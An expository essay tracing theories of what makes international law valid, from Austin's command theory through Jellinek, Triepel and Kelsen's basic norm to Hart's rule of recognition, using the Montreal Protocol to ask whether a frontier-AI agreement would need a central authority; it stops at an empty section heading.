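# Where ultimate legal validity lies in international law, and whether an international AI regime needs a central authority

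## What legal validity is, and what a central authority would do

International law is the body of rules that binds states in their dealings with each other. It includes treaties on trade, borders, weapons and pollution, and older unwritten rules such as the immunity of diplomats. Unlike a country's law, it has no parliament above its subjects, no single written constitution, and no court with a general power to hear cases against states without their consent. Lawyers and philosophers have argued since the early nineteenth century about what ultimately makes its rules valid, and some have doubted that it is law at all. The argument now has practical importance because governments and researchers are discussing agreements on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time), and they disagree about whether such an agreement would need a world agency to run it.

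It is easy to confuse the question of whether the law has a highest rule, from which the other rules get their validity, with the question of whether a given arrangement among states has a body that can bind or overrule its members. The first question is about norms and the second is about institutions, and a yes to one does not settle the other.

### Validity, efficacy, enforcement and legitimacy

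A rule is legally valid when it belongs to a legal order. Validity is separate from whether people obey the rule (its efficacy), whether anyone acts against those who break it (its enforcement), and whether its claim to obedience is justified (its legitimacy). The four usually occur together, but a rule can lack any one of them and still have the others.

A motorway speed limit that nine in ten drivers exceed is valid but ineffective, and a rule between states can be too. In *Theorizing the Sources of International Law*, the legal theorist Samantha Besson argues that a rule of customary law, once it exists, remains valid when some states violate it. In her view, denying this confuses a rule with the conduct of those who respect it.

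A rule can also be legally valid without enforcement. When the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) entered into force in January 1989, it contained a timetable for limiting chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other ozone-depleting chemicals, but no procedure for dealing with states that missed the limits. Article 8 left the parties to work one out, starting at their first meeting. The limits were already law. Conversely, a gang that collects protection money from every shop in a street enforces its demands and is obeyed, but those demands have no legal validity.

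As for legitimacy, the pass laws of apartheid South Africa were valid, the police enforced them, and they were unjust. A fair and well-drafted treaty that no state has ratified may have everything to recommend it and still not be law. Besson treats legality and legitimacy as separate questions for this reason, and denies that there is any general duty to obey the law just because it is law. (She does tie the two together at one point: states should make law in such a way that it can at least claim to be legitimate.)

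One rule depends on what states accept, although it can look like a moral test of validity. Under Article 53 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties, a treaty is void if it conflicts with a peremptory norm, a rule of general international law that no treaty or custom may set aside. Article 53 defines a peremptory norm as one that the international community of states "as a whole" accepts and recognises as allowing no exceptions. An agreement between two governments to commit genocide would be void on this ground. Moral horror at genocide presumably explains why states accept the ban, but the agreement would be void because they accept it.

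### Where rules of international law come from

Lawyers call the recognised ways of making law its sources. Crawford, in *Sources of International Law*, treats them as a membership test, under which a rule may count as part of international law if a recognised source supports it. The usual list is Article 38 of the Statute of the International Court of Justice, the principal court of the United Nations. The International Court of Justice (2019) has noted that the text goes back to 1920, when drafters wrote it for the court's predecessor in the League of Nations era. Shaw's textbook *International Law* reports wide agreement that the list is the most authoritative and complete statement of the sources.

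Article 38 has three main entries. The first is treaties, which are written agreements between states under international law. The second is custom, or "general practice accepted as law", which exists when states generally behave in a certain way and do so in the belief that the law requires it. This raises an old puzzle, because the first states to follow a new custom would have to believe, mistakenly, that it was already law. Besson, building on the philosopher John Tasioulas, answers that the belief that creates a custom differs from the belief that later sustains it. At the start, states need only believe that others will follow a common practice and that they should therefore follow it too.

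The third entry is general principles of law. The Peace Palace Library, a law library in The Hague, describes these as principles the court adapts from national legal systems and uses when no treaty or custom covers a matter. Article 38 also lists court decisions and scholarly writings, but only as aids to finding out what the rules are.

The list does not rank the sources. In most countries a statute overrides a custom, but Besson finds no such general priority between treaty and custom in international law. She attributes this partly to the lack of a world legislature whose laws would deserve priority. Peremptory norms do prevail over other rules, but they do so because of their content, and they can arise from more than one source. She also thinks that the list is becoming outdated and that states increasingly recognise unilateral acts (chiefly those of international organisations) and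 concerted acts by states that fall short of a treaty as further sources.

### Consent, and states outside a treaty

A treaty binds the states that agree to it. They can consent by signing it, exchanging documents, ratifying it, or acceding later to a treaty that others negotiated. Large treaties commonly require ratification after signature, and many governments seek approval at home between the two steps. Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, a state that has signed such a treaty but not ratified it must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends once the state makes clear that it will not join.

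Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations or rights for a state outside it without that state's consent. Under the articles that follow, the state must accept an obligation expressly and in writing, but the law presumes its assent to a right unless there is some sign to the contrary. However, a rule that first appeared in a treaty can later become custom, and it then binds outside states as custom.

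The ozone agreements show how literally states take this. Every country in the world has ratified them, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP, 2018). Yet when the parties extended the Montreal Protocol in Kigali in 2016 to cover hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), coolants that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate, each state had to ratify again. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) counted 169 ratifications on 7 November 2025. A year later allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a news report from the climate conference in Antalya, put the number at 176 of 198 parties. The other 22, among them Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, have no duty under the amendment to cut HFCs, and the 176 cannot impose one by voting. The parties to a treaty can, however, change the terms on which they trade with outsiders, as they do under the Montreal Protocol.

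### Two chains of validity

We can ask why a rule is law, then ask the same question about each answer. These answers form a chain of validity, and lawyers use "ultimate validity" to mean the point where the chain stops.

Suppose a warden fines a driver for parking on a particular street. The fine is valid because a town by-law forbids parking there and allows wardens to issue fines. The by-law is valid because a statute gives town councils power over parking. The statute is valid because parliament passed it in the way the constitution requires. An earlier constitution may have authorised the current one, but no higher enactment authorised the first. Courts, police and parliament all treat the constitution as supreme, so in practice the chain ends there.

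The duty of the United States to consume no CFCs comes from Article 2A of the Montreal Protocol, which sets the permitted level at zero from 1996 for industrial countries, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential. The parties fixed that date at a meeting in Copenhagen in November 1992. The protocol gives the meeting the power to do this, and the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* records that the Copenhagen changes bind all parties on that basis. The protocol binds the United States because the United States ratified it.

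Ratifying a treaty obliges a state to keep it because of *pacta sunt servanda*, the rule that treaties in force bind their parties and that the parties must perform them in good faith. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention states this rule but cannot be its foundation, because the convention is itself a treaty, and a treaty cannot be what makes treaties binding. The convention also doesn't apply to every state or every treaty. It has 119 parties, and the United States signed it but never ratified it. Under Article 4, it covers only treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, yet older treaties are also accepted as binding. The drafters seem to have understood that the rule didn't depend on the convention, since the preamble notes that it is already "universally recognized".

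The duty to keep treaties must therefore rest on something else, and the usual candidate is custom. Article 38 lists custom as a source, but Article 38 is part of a treaty too. Diego Mejía-Lemos, in *Custom and the Regulation of 'the Sources of International Law'*, quotes the standard reply from the treatise by Jennings and Watts that the article cannot create the validity of the sources it lists, since it belongs to one of them. The second chain ends at custom, because appealing to a customary rule that custom makes law would be what the Israeli jurist Yoram Dinstein called begging the question: one would have to accept custom as a source before the rule could count.

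Practising lawyers mostly don't pursue the question further. Sir Michael Wood, who reported to the United Nations on how to identify custom, thought it perhaps unnecessary to settle whether the rules about custom are themselves custom, and cited an earlier author's warning about "metaphysical regions". Mejía-Lemos points out that states regulate the sources of law all the time, by citing Article 38 in arbitration agreements, in other treaties and in their own courts, and that this practice deserves the same legal scrutiny as any other. His complaint about neglect is fair, but it is harder to see how the practice resolves the circularity, since it would have to count as law-making before it could create rules about how law is made. Besson concludes that the "source of sources" cannot itself be legal in the ordinary sense of coming from one of the sources it identifies.

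This problem is not peculiar to international law, because the chain behind the parking fine ran out as well. A national chain usually ends in a constitution with courts to apply it, while the international one ends in the conduct and shared assumptions of nearly two hundred governments, of which Article 38 is the best-known summary. Hans Kelsen held that jurists presuppose a "basic norm" at the end of the chain, and H. L. A. Hart looked there for a practice among officials, which he called the "rule of recognition".

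### The four tasks of a central authority

A central authority could do at least four jobs, which are making rules, verifying that parties comply, judging disputes, and enforcing. A regime can centralise any of these and leave the rest to the parties. Much disagreement about whether a treaty needs a central authority comes from people having different jobs in mind.

Mejía-Lemos recounts that when the United Nations was founded in 1945, the Philippines proposed giving the General Assembly legislative powers, and the other states rejected the idea. But bodies with narrower legislative powers do exist. Under Article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol, the parties can tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. They must first try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided they include a majority of the developing countries with special terms under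 the protocol and a majority of the other parties. The decision then binds every party, including those that voted against it. This gives a common body real rule-making power, but within limits. Adding HFCs required an amendment, which is why 22 states can still stay out of the HFC rules, and any party may leave the protocol on a year's notice after its first four years of obligations.

Verification, which is how parties gain confidence that the others are complying, is much less centralised under the same treaty. Each party counts its own production, imports and exports and sends the figures to a secretariat, which compiles and circulates them. Article 7 does not provide for inspectors. An independent check on the totals would have to come from atmospheric measurements, and UNEP's *Issues for discussion* (2026), a note for the parties' meeting in Kigali that November, mentions work on choosing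 sites where instruments could monitor regional emissions.

Judging can be done by a court or by a body with weaker powers. The International Court of Justice has fifteen judges and can rule on any question of international law, but only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, whether for one case, through a treaty clause, or by a standing declaration. Under the Montreal Protocol, the parties in effect judge one another. Day to day, they rely on an Implementation Committee of ten parties, two from each of five regional groups, which the other parties elect for two-year terms. The committee considers suspected failures to comply and makes recommendations to the full meeting of the parties.

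States have centralised enforcement less than any other task, though people tend to think of it first. The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions that bind every member, but most treaties have no comparable means of enforcement. The general law leaves the parties to respond to a breach themselves. If one state commits a material breach, Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows the others, under certain conditions, to suspend or end the treaty.

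A common body need not have any of these powers. The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund is an important institution that pays developing countries' compliance costs but does not command anyone. According to allAfrica, the parties agreed on $695 million for the fund for 2027 to 2029.

### A highest norm and a highest institution

Governments made treaties for centuries before there was a standing world court, and they treated keeping them as a legal duty. A jurist in 1880 could have held that the highest norm of international law was that states ought to follow their settled customs, and could have traced every treaty obligation back to it. The jurist might have been wrong about the norm, but the lack of a secretariat or a bench of judges would not have counted against it. A highest norm is the point where legal justification ends, and it can exist without anyone being in charge. Besson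 adds that even a single agreed test for what counts as law does not require any ranking among the sources that pass it, let alone among institutions.

Peremptory norms, such as the ban on genocide, are "highest" in a different sense. They override conflicting treaties, but they are not the source of other norms' legal validity. The ban on genocide, for example, is not what makes a fishing agreement valid.

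The European Union is the opposite case. It has powerful common bodies, including a legislature and a court whose decisions apply directly in its member states, but no agreed highest norm. Lando Kirchmair's *Who Has the Final Say?* describes the Union's law as taking precedence over national law and as valid independently of it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, however, held in 2009 that European integration cannot override the core of the German constitution. Each side can therefore trace its rules to a different highest norm.

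Kirchmair finds this unsatisfactory. He argues that rules from overlapping legal orders constantly conflict, and that without a common standard each side can only settle the conflict on its own terms. Besson is less concerned, because the political communities behind these legal orders only partly overlap and a single ranking is unlikely to fit them all. Kirchmair may well be right that lawyers need a better answer for the hard cases, but the Union's institutions have legislated and decided cases for decades without one.

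## From Austin's sovereign to Kelsen's basic norm

A chain of legal validity can most simply end with somebody whom everyone else obeys. The English barrister John Austin built a theory of law on that idea in lectures at the University of London, which he published as *The Province of Jurisprudence Determined* (1832). He concluded that international law is not really law. Much of the later theory is an attempt to avoid that conclusion without inventing a world ruler.

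### Austin's command theory

Austin thought that a law was a kind of command. He defined a command as a wish that one party expresses to another, with the power and intention to harm the other if they do not comply. He called the threatened harm a sanction, and he held that anyone liable to it has a duty, even if there is only the smallest chance of the smallest harm. A command counts as a law when it covers a class of acts, so a lawgiver's order that thieves shall hang is a law, but a judge's order to hang a particular thief is not.

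Fathers give their children commands of this general kind too, so Austin needed a narrower category for the law that lawyers study. He called it positive law, and it comes from a sovereign. As Payandeh (2010), in *The Concept of International Law in the Jurisprudence of H.L.A. Hart*, summarises the definition, a sovereign is someone whom the bulk of a society habitually obeys and who does not habitually obey any other human superior. Austin's argument about international law then runs as follows:

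1. Positive law consists of commands that a sovereign gives to its subjects and backs with sanctions.
2. Independent states have no sovereign above them.
3. Therefore the rules that independent states observe among themselves are not positive law.

Austin put these rules under "positive morality", together with the law of honour and the rules of fashion. "Positive" means only that human beings made them, and "morality" does not imply that they are good. General opinion creates and enforces such rules, sometimes very effectively. Most European countries had outlawed duelling, for example, but Austin observed that a gentleman might fight anyway because his own class would despise him if he refused. The fact that states usually keep their treaties therefore does not refute Austin, who could say that they are following a rule of positive morality.

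Austin treated custom similarly. Within a country, he argued, a custom becomes law when judges decide cases by it and so put the sovereign's sanctions behind it. States have no common sovereign whose judges could do this, so their customs remain morality. If Austin was right, the duty of the United States to consume no CFCs, which comes from the Montreal Protocol and ultimately from custom, rests on morality rather than law.

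Later writers mostly accepted that states have no sovereign above them, but attacked the claim that law consists of a sovereign's commands. Payandeh sets out Hart's 1961 objections. Rules about how to make a contract or pass a statute give people powers rather than orders. Legislators have to obey their own statutes. A new monarch's first statute is law even though nobody has yet formed a habit of obeying that monarch. International law also contains many rules that confer powers, including those on how to conclude a treaty. These objections seem decisive against the command theory, and Austin's argument fails with it. But that failure doesn't show that international law is law, or what makes it valid.

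### The will of states

Some German jurists kept the idea that law comes from somebody's will, but looked for that will in the states themselves. Georg Jellinek argued in 1880 that a state creates its own international obligations by limiting itself. In the 1927 *Lotus* case, a dispute between France and Turkey after a collision at sea, the Permanent Court of International Justice similarly held that the rules binding states "emanate from their own free will".

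But a state that can bind itself by its own will can presumably release itself the same way. Austin had already argued that a "law" a man sets for himself is only an intention, because any punishment for breaking it depends on his own will. Yet if the United States decided today to start making CFCs again, the Montreal Protocol would still bind it until its notice of withdrawal ran out. Jellinek's defenders can reply that the state's earlier decision prevails over its later one. But that requires a rule that promises outlast a change of mind, and the state's will cannot be the source of that rule.

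Heinrich Triepel tried to repair the theory in 1899 by replacing the separate wills of states with their common will. This is an improvement, since one state cannot revoke a common will alone. But it doesn't explain why a state that no longer shares the common will must still follow it, or why a newly independent state is bound by customary rules it had no part in making. Saying that the new state tacitly consents explains little if it has no way to refuse.

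Triepel is better known for dualism, the view that national and international law are separate legal orders. He described them as "two circles, which possibly touch, but never cross each other". National law comes from the will of a single state and governs the people in it, while international law comes from the common will of states and governs only states. Neither can repeal the other. A treaty takes effect inside a country only when the country turns it into national law. On this view, a company that makes CFCs may break a national statute but can't break the Montreal Protocol, because the Protocol binds only states.

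Kirchmair's chapter *Dualism and Kelsenian Monism* credits Triepel's theory with helping international law to become independent, when others had treated it as merely the "external" law of each state. But Kirchmair thinks the theory is out of date. Treaties now give rights directly to individuals, as the International Court of Justice found in *LaGrand* (Germany v. United States, 2001). An international organisation would also need a separate ground of validity in each member state, which is hard to reconcile with it having one set of rules. Kirchmair adds that dualists cannot account for conflicts between national and international rules, because Triepel thought the two never had the same content. This last criticism is easier to answer, because a dualist could drop Triepel's claim about content and still hold that the two orders have different foundations.

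### Kelsen's regress argument

The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen agreed with Austin that law works through coercion. But he denied that a command or an act of will could make anything binding, because somebody's wanting something is only a fact. He called his theory of law "pure" because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law*, it studies law alone, without moralising or reducing law to natural or social science.

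Kelsen began by asking why a norm is valid, meaning why people ought to follow it. He thought the answer would also explain which legal order the norm belongs to. In *The Dynamic Aspect of Law*, from his book *Pure Theory of Law*, he argued that no fact can be the reason. Even if God did issue the Ten Commandments on Mount Sinai, we can conclude that people ought to keep them only if we also assume that people ought to obey God. The reason a norm is valid must therefore be another, higher norm.

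The same question then arises about the higher norm, and the search can't go on forever. It must stop at the basic norm, which nobody created and which we presuppose when we treat the other norms as valid. If an authority had created it, that authority would have needed a still higher norm giving it the power to do so.

Kelsen asks what makes a hanging an execution and not a murder. A court ordered it under a criminal statute, and we can trace the statute's authority back, as we did for the parking fine, to a first constitution that no earlier law authorised, typically one made after a revolution or at the founding of a new state. To call the hanging an execution, we have to assume that people ought to behave as that first constitution prescribes. This assumption is the basic norm. In Kelsen's fuller version, it is that coercion ought to be applied under the conditions and in the manner that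 the first constitution and the norms made under it prescribe.

The basic norm does not require the law to be good, and Kelsen accepted that "any kind of content might be law". Particular rules are valid because somebody made them in the authorised way, not because they follow from the basic norm as "do not lie" might follow from a general moral principle.

However, jurists can presuppose only a basic norm that refers to a constitution people by and large obey and officials by and large apply. If a revolution succeeds, jurists presuppose a new basic norm, and old statutes stay in force only because the new constitution takes them over. If it fails, the revolutionaries' acts are treason. Kelsen held that effectiveness is a condition of validity but not the reason for it. He compared it to food, which a person needs to stay alive, though being alive is not the same as being fed. A single rule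 can stay valid despite many breaches, as a speed limit does when most drivers exceed it, but Kelsen thought a rule could lose its validity if nobody ever obeyed or applied it.

Kelsen argues that no one can describe a hanging as a lawful execution without assuming something that the physical facts don't supply. This doesn't prove that anyone ought to obey the law, and he conceded that a "theoretical anarchist" could look at courts and prisons and see only power. His claim is convincing, but it is less clear that the assumption has to be a norm above the constitution. Hart later ended the chain of validity at the practice of officials instead.

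### The basic norm of international law

In international law the chain of validity runs back to custom, so Kelsen needed a norm that gives custom its validity. Edwards (2025), in *Hans Kelsen, international law and the 'primitive' legal order*, traces his attempts to formulate it. In 1920 Kelsen listed *pacta sunt servanda* among several basic principles. His follower Josef Kunz objected in 1934 that this was itself a customary rule, so it could not be the foundation of custom. In the same year Kelsen wrote that the basic norm must make custom, the reciprocal behaviour of states, a fact that creates law. He offered a wording in 1945: "The States ought to behave as they have customarily behaved."

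This avoids the circularity of saying that a customary rule makes custom legally binding. The norm behind custom is not itself customary. Lawyers assume it whenever they treat the general practice of states as a source of law. Kelsen's regress argument explains why nothing that states enact could fill the gap behind custom, though one could object that his basic norm only gives that gap a name.

Edwards finds several faults in the wording of Kelsen's basic norm. The norm prescribes how states should behave, although Kelsen held that legal norms prescribe when coercion should follow. In 1960 Kelsen added a version under which states ought to use coercion against one another as custom provides. This version fits his theory better, but it implies that states sometimes ought to go to war, an odd presupposition for a lifelong advocate of peace through law. The norm also takes the existence of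 states for granted, although in Kelsen's theory international law itself determines what counts as a state. And it assumes that states behave with some regularity, although their conduct during Kelsen's lifetime ranged from friendship to extermination. Hart instead objected that the norm merely repeated the fact that states accept certain rules.

Mitchell (2019), in *International Law as a Coercive Order*, accuses Kelsen of changing his definition of the basic norm during and after the Second World War mainly to justify changes in institutions. The dates only partly support this. Kelsen kept changing the wording until 1960, but he had settled on custom in 1934, well before the war.

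### One legal order, with either law on top

Kelsen rejected Triepel's two circles in favour of monism. Jurists regard national and international law as valid at the same time, and Kelsen thought that two valid norms could no more contradict each other than two true statements could. He concluded that both bodies of law must belong to one consistent system, with a single basic norm. He called this unity an "epistemological postulate", a condition of understanding law rather than something he had observed about governments. The idea came from neo-Kantian philosophy. Just as a scientist orders a chaos of sense impressions into a unified picture of nature, a jurist was supposed to order a mass of statutes and rulings into a consistent whole.

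National law does conflict with international law. Kelsen denied in 1920 that it could, but his later answer was better. If a parliament orders factories to produce CFCs in breach of the Montreal Protocol, the statute remains valid, the factories must comply, and the state is liable to the other parties. As Edwards explains, one norm can require an act while another penalises whoever enforces the first. This may be unfair to the people subject to both, but it is not a logical contradiction.

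But this answer undermines the argument for unity. If such norms don't contradict each other within one legal order, they don't contradict each other across two, so a single system has no inconsistency to remove. Tammelo, in *Relations between the International Legal Order and the Municipal Legal Orders*, gives the example of a man with two nationalities whose countries are at war and both call him up. He must break one country's law or the other's, but we don't conclude that the two countries share a legal system. Kirchmair also attacks the philosophical background. Kant asked how our thinking can be valid of the world, while Kelsen asked when a norm is valid, and Kirchmair thinks the two projects have little in common except the word "valid".

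Kelsen had another argument that doesn't depend on Kant. International law determines where and when each national legal order is valid, and it treats a government with effective control of a territory as entitled to make law there. A country's first constitution can therefore get its validity from that rule instead of from a presupposed norm of its own. This also explains why a country's treaties normally survive a revolution even though its constitution does not.

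But Kelsen thought that one could equally well start from national law. A French jurist could presuppose the French constitution, note that France recognises international law, and treat international law as valid for that reason. Other countries' laws would then be valid too, because international law authorises their governments. A Brazilian jurist could do the same starting from Brazil's constitution. Kelsen saw no logical error in deriving the law of the whole world from one country's constitution, strange as it sounds.

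Kelsen held that legal science gives no grounds for choosing between these arrangements, because the choice doesn't change the content of any rule. Under either one, the same treaties bind the same states, and a statute that breaches a treaty is still valid national law and still a breach. He thought people choose for political reasons, and that nationalists tend to put their own state on top while pacifists put international law there. He sympathized with the pacifists.

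The choice is probably not quite so harmless. If international law is valid in France only because France recognises it, we have to ask what happens when France stops recognising it, which is also the objection to Jellinek. Tammelo accepts that there are different starting points but gives up the idea of a single legal order. Under British law, Parliament can make or unmake any law, but under international law Britain is subordinate. Both statements can be correct because each describes what one legal order provides, and Tammelo sees no higher positive law that could decide between them.

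### Sanctions carried out by states

Kelsen still had to show that international law is coercive, since he distinguished law from morality by its use of coercion. In *General Theory of Law and State* (1945), he explained that morality simply forbids murder, while the law provides that if one man commits murder, another man designated by the legal order shall use coercion against him. International law has no police, but Kelsen argued in *Collective Security and Collective Self-Defense Under the Charter of the United Nations* (1948) that general international law authorises the injured state itself to respond with reprisals or war. A reprisal is an otherwise illegal act, such as seizing another state's property, that a state may carry out in response to a wrong.

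Kelsen's model was the blood feud. In a society without courts, a victim's relatives may kill in revenge, but nobody may kill without provocation. He described the avenger as an "organ" of the community, because the community's rules authorise the killing. In his view the community even has a monopoly on force, in the sense that force is lawful only when its rules allow it. He called international law "primitive" because it works the same way. Custom takes the place of a legislature and self-help that of a police force, and a whole population may suffer for what its government did.

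In the 1930s Kelsen also believed that international law would evolve towards central institutions, as national law had. He drew on a since-discredited biological theory that an embryo repeats the evolution of its species. Edwards reports that Kelsen largely dropped this line of thought after 1945, and his account of sanctions doesn't need it. One of his own examples counts against his prediction. In 1936 he explained that treaties imposed by force were valid because primitive law does not distinguish free from forced consent. Article 52 of the Vienna Convention now voids treaties obtained by unlawful force. States made that change without setting up a world legislature, so a legal order can evidently develop without becoming centralised.

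### Self-help and mere force

Suppose state A accuses state B of breaking a fishing treaty and seizes some of B's trawlers. B denies the accusation, calls the seizure illegal, and seizes some of A's ships in return. Each claims to be carrying out a sanction on behalf of the international community, and no court has jurisdiction. To an outsider, this looks like two navies seizing each other's ships, with the stronger likely to win. Critics can fairly ask what Kelsen gains by calling these seizures law enforcement.

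Kelsen would reply that lawful force and mere force often look alike, as in the hanging, but differ in whether a norm authorises the act. Here that depends on whether B broke the treaty, which has an answer even if A and B never agree on it. National law also lets people use force in self-defence before any judge has ruled, though a judge can review it afterwards, which may not happen between A and B. Self-help is therefore different from mere force, although there may be nobody with the power to settle which one has occurred.

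This reply works only if there are rules about when states may use force. A sanction responds to a wrong, so war could not be a sanction if any state could lawfully go to war for any reason. Kelsen therefore relied on the principle of just war, under which a state may fight only in response to a wrong. Many jurists before 1914 thought sovereign states were free to go to war as they pleased, and if they were right, Kelsen's account does not fit the law of that period. He also admitted that nothing kept the severity of the response in proportion to the wrong, which he called "one of the worst lacks in the technique of international law".

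Kelsen's own condition of effectiveness creates a further difficulty, because it makes a legal order valid only if people by and large obey and apply its norms. If strong states retaliated whenever it suited them and weak states never could, the use of force would depend on power and have little to do with who had broken the law. The rules about sanctions would then fail Kelsen's test. Whether states actually behave this way is an empirical question that no definition of law can settle.

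Since 1945 the United Nations Charter has forbidden states to use force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. An injured state may take countermeasures, such as suspending obligations towards the offender, but it may not go to war over a broken fishing treaty. Kelsen's definition therefore holds only if withdrawing a trade concession counts as coercion, which stretches the word considerably. Otherwise, one must give up the assumption he shared with Austin, that rules need sanctions behind them to be law.

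## Hart in 1961: international law as a set of rules, not a system

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the Oxford legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart rejected the assumption that rules need sanctions behind them to be law. He argued that Austin's theory had no place for the idea of a rule, and that nobody can explain law without it. Dropping the sanctions requirement allowed him to call international law real law. But he also wrote that it was "not a system but a set of rules", because states had no basic rule that gave general tests of validity. International lawyers have objected to this second claim ever since, and Hart's readers still disagree about what he thought was missing.

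### Obligation without a threat

Hart's chapter *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules* discusses a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. If the man pays, we would say that he was obliged to, but not that he had an obligation to. Unlike "he had an obligation", "he was obliged" is mostly a statement about what he believed and why he acted. A conscript has an obligation to report for service even if he has bribed the police and nobody will ever come for him. Saying so is not a contradiction, but it would be if an obligation were just a likelihood of suffering for disobedience, as Austin thought.

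Hart held that a group has a rule when its members regularly behave in some way and treat that behaviour as a standard, so that they criticise anyone who departs from it and think the criticism justified. He called this attitude the internal point of view. An outsider who records only the movements of cars at a traffic light can learn to predict that they will stop when it turns red, but will miss that the drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. A smuggler who worries that customs officers will seize his CFCs sees the Montreal Protocol from outside, while a ministry lawyer who refuses an import licence because the protocol forbids it sees it from inside.

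Hart thought that rules impose obligations when people insist on conformity and put serious pressure on offenders. Rules of grammar don't meet this test, so someone who says "you was" breaks a rule without violating a duty. The pressure need not come from officials, and it may amount to no more than hostility and reproach. So before he turned to international law, Hart had already defined obligation in a way that did not require a police force.

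### Primary and secondary rules

Primary rules require or forbid actions. Secondary rules give people powers to identify and change the primary rules, and to decide whether somebody has broken them.

Hart imagined a society with only primary rules, and so without a legislature, courts or officials of any kind. He thought it could survive if it was small and close-knit, lived in a stable environment, and had a majority who took the internal point of view. Any other society would run into three problems:

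- **Uncertainty.** When people disagreed about what the rules were, they would have no text or official to settle the matter.
- **Static rules.** Rules could change only slowly, as habits hardened into duties or old duties lapsed. In an extreme case, which Hart doubted had ever fully existed, people could not even release one another from a duty.
- **Inefficiency.** Arguments over whether somebody had broken a rule could go on for ever, because nobody had the authority to end them. Injured people would also have to punish offenders themselves, which could lead to feuds. Hart considered the lack of authoritative verdicts much more serious, and noted that many societies had remedied it long before they had official punishment.

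Hart's remedy for uncertainty is a rule of recognition, which identifies some feature that marks a rule as one of the group's. That feature can be as simple as appearing in a list on a public monument. The crucial step is that people accept the inscription as the proper way to settle doubts, not that the rules are written down. Once people accept it, the rules are no longer a loose collection, and Hart saw in this "in embryonic form, the idea of a legal system". A modern rule of recognition is more complicated, usually covering several sources, such as statutes, customs and court decisions, and ranking them in case they conflict.

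Rules of change let somebody introduce new rules and repeal old ones. Hart noted that they resemble the legal powers of private individuals, and he credited Kelsen with the insight that two people who sign a contract are legislating, in a small way, for themselves. Rules of adjudication give somebody the authority to decide whether a person has broken a rule. They also imply a rough rule of recognition, because a court that finds a breach also finds that the rule exists.

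Hart thought that each of these cures could count as a step from the pre-legal to the legal world, and that a society with all of them indisputably had a legal system. But he did not define law as the combination of all of them, and he warned that people properly use the word "law" for cases that lack the combination and only resemble the central case, the law of a modern state.

### The rule of recognition as a practice

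For Hart, a national chain of validity ends at the rule of recognition. His example in *The Foundations of a Legal System* is an Oxfordshire by-law. Like the parking fine, it gets its validity through a chain of enactments, which ends at the rule that what the Queen in Parliament enacts is law. Hart thought it was misplaced to ask what makes this last rule valid. Being valid means passing the tests in the rule of recognition, so that rule can itself be neither valid nor invalid. He compared it to the metre bar in Paris, then the standard for all measurement in metres. It makes no sense to say that we assume the bar is the correct length but can't prove it, because being correct means matching the bar.

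Kelsen also ended the chain at something that no higher law validates, but he said that jurists presuppose its validity. Hart found this misleading. A judge who calls a statute valid takes it for granted that courts and officials generally use the same test, but this is a belief about a fact, which anyone can check by looking at how the courts identify law. Unlike a statute, which can be valid even if everybody ignores it, a rule of recognition exists only as long as people use it.

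Gardner adds in *Hart, H.L.A. (1907-92)* that nobody ever legislates a rule of recognition. Officials, mainly judges, make it through their accumulated acts, developing it gradually and accidentally while they think they are only applying it. So the English chain also ends in a custom, although one of officials.

Hart also distinguished the ultimate rule from the supreme source of law, which is the source that prevails when sources conflict. In England, the rule of recognition ranks statute above custom. Customs are still law because that rule includes them, not because Parliament silently permits them. A supreme source also doesn't have to be an all-powerful legislature. If a constitution puts some of its clauses beyond amendment, those clauses are supreme and nobody has unlimited power to legislate.

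Hart set two conditions for the existence of a legal system. Private citizens must generally obey the valid rules, for whatever reason, and officials must accept the secondary rules as common standards and criticise one another for departing from them. In a simple society without officials, most people must accept the rules as common standards, which Hart called taking the internal point of view, or there would be no rules. In a modern state, only officials could take that view. Hart warned that such a society might be "deplorably sheeplike" and that the sheep might end in the slaughterhouse.

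### Replies to the sceptics

Hart turned to international law in Chapter X, the last in the book. He granted that international law had no legislature, no courts with compulsory jurisdiction and no centrally organised sanctions. As Payandeh recounts, Hart then answered those who concluded that its rules were therefore not law.

The crude argument about sanctions is that states have no obligations because nobody punishes them for breaches. Hart had already disposed of that with the gunman. A better argument is that every national legal system has to forbid violence and back the ban with official force, so international law must do the same. Hart agreed about national systems. Individuals are roughly equal in strength and have many chances to harm one another, so without official punishment those who kept the rules would be at the mercy of those who didn't. But an invasion is public, other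 states may join in, and even a strong attacker can't be confident of the result. These risks deter war without any central body. States are also so unequal that organised sanctions could not reliably restrain the strongest. (Hart did not think that the United Nations had solved this, since a veto could paralyse the Security Council.)

This argument is persuasive about war, which Hart was discussing, but weaker for rules that states can break secretly. A government that lets a factory make banned chemicals does not face the risks an invader does, and other governments may not find out for years. Hart's account of obligation explains how the ban can bind that government, but his point about natural deterrents gives no reason to expect the government to comply.

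Other sceptics argued that a sovereign state cannot have legal duties because a sovereign is above the law. Hart replied that a sovereign state is an autonomous one, and that the rules determine how much autonomy states have. If the rules forbid conquest, sovereignty does not include a freedom to conquer. He rejected Jellinek's theory because it presupposes a rule that promises bind. He added that consent cannot explain why a state that acquires new territory comes under new rules. A landlocked country that gains a coast takes on the duties of a coastal state even if it never agreed to them.

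Hart also rejected Austin's suggestion that international law is a kind of morality. He pointed out that governments distinguish the two. When they argue about international law, they cite treaties, precedents and legal writers, and often don't mention right and wrong. Many of the rules are also morally indifferent. For example, the Montreal Protocol's limit of zero CFCs for industrial countries started in 1996, and there is no moral reason to prefer that year to 1997. States can also change legal rules deliberately, whereas nobody can repeal a moral rule by agreement. Governments may feel a moral duty to obey international law, but they may also obey out of long-term self-interest or habit, and Hart saw no reason why the law should depend on any one motive.

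### The charge of useless reduplication

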